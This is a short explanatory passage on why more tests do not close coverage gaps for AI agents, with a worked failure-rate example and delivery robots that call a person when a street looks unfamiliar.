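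Running more of the same tests doesn't close gaps in what they cover. Suppose that 1% of the situations an agent meets in use are of a kind missing from its tests, and that it hurts someone in a tenth of them. It will then hurt someone about once in every thousand situations, even if it has passed a million tests without an injury. A delivery company can reduce that rate without knowing what the missing situations are by having its robots stop and call a person when a street looks unlike those in the tests, but only if the robots can detect the difference.
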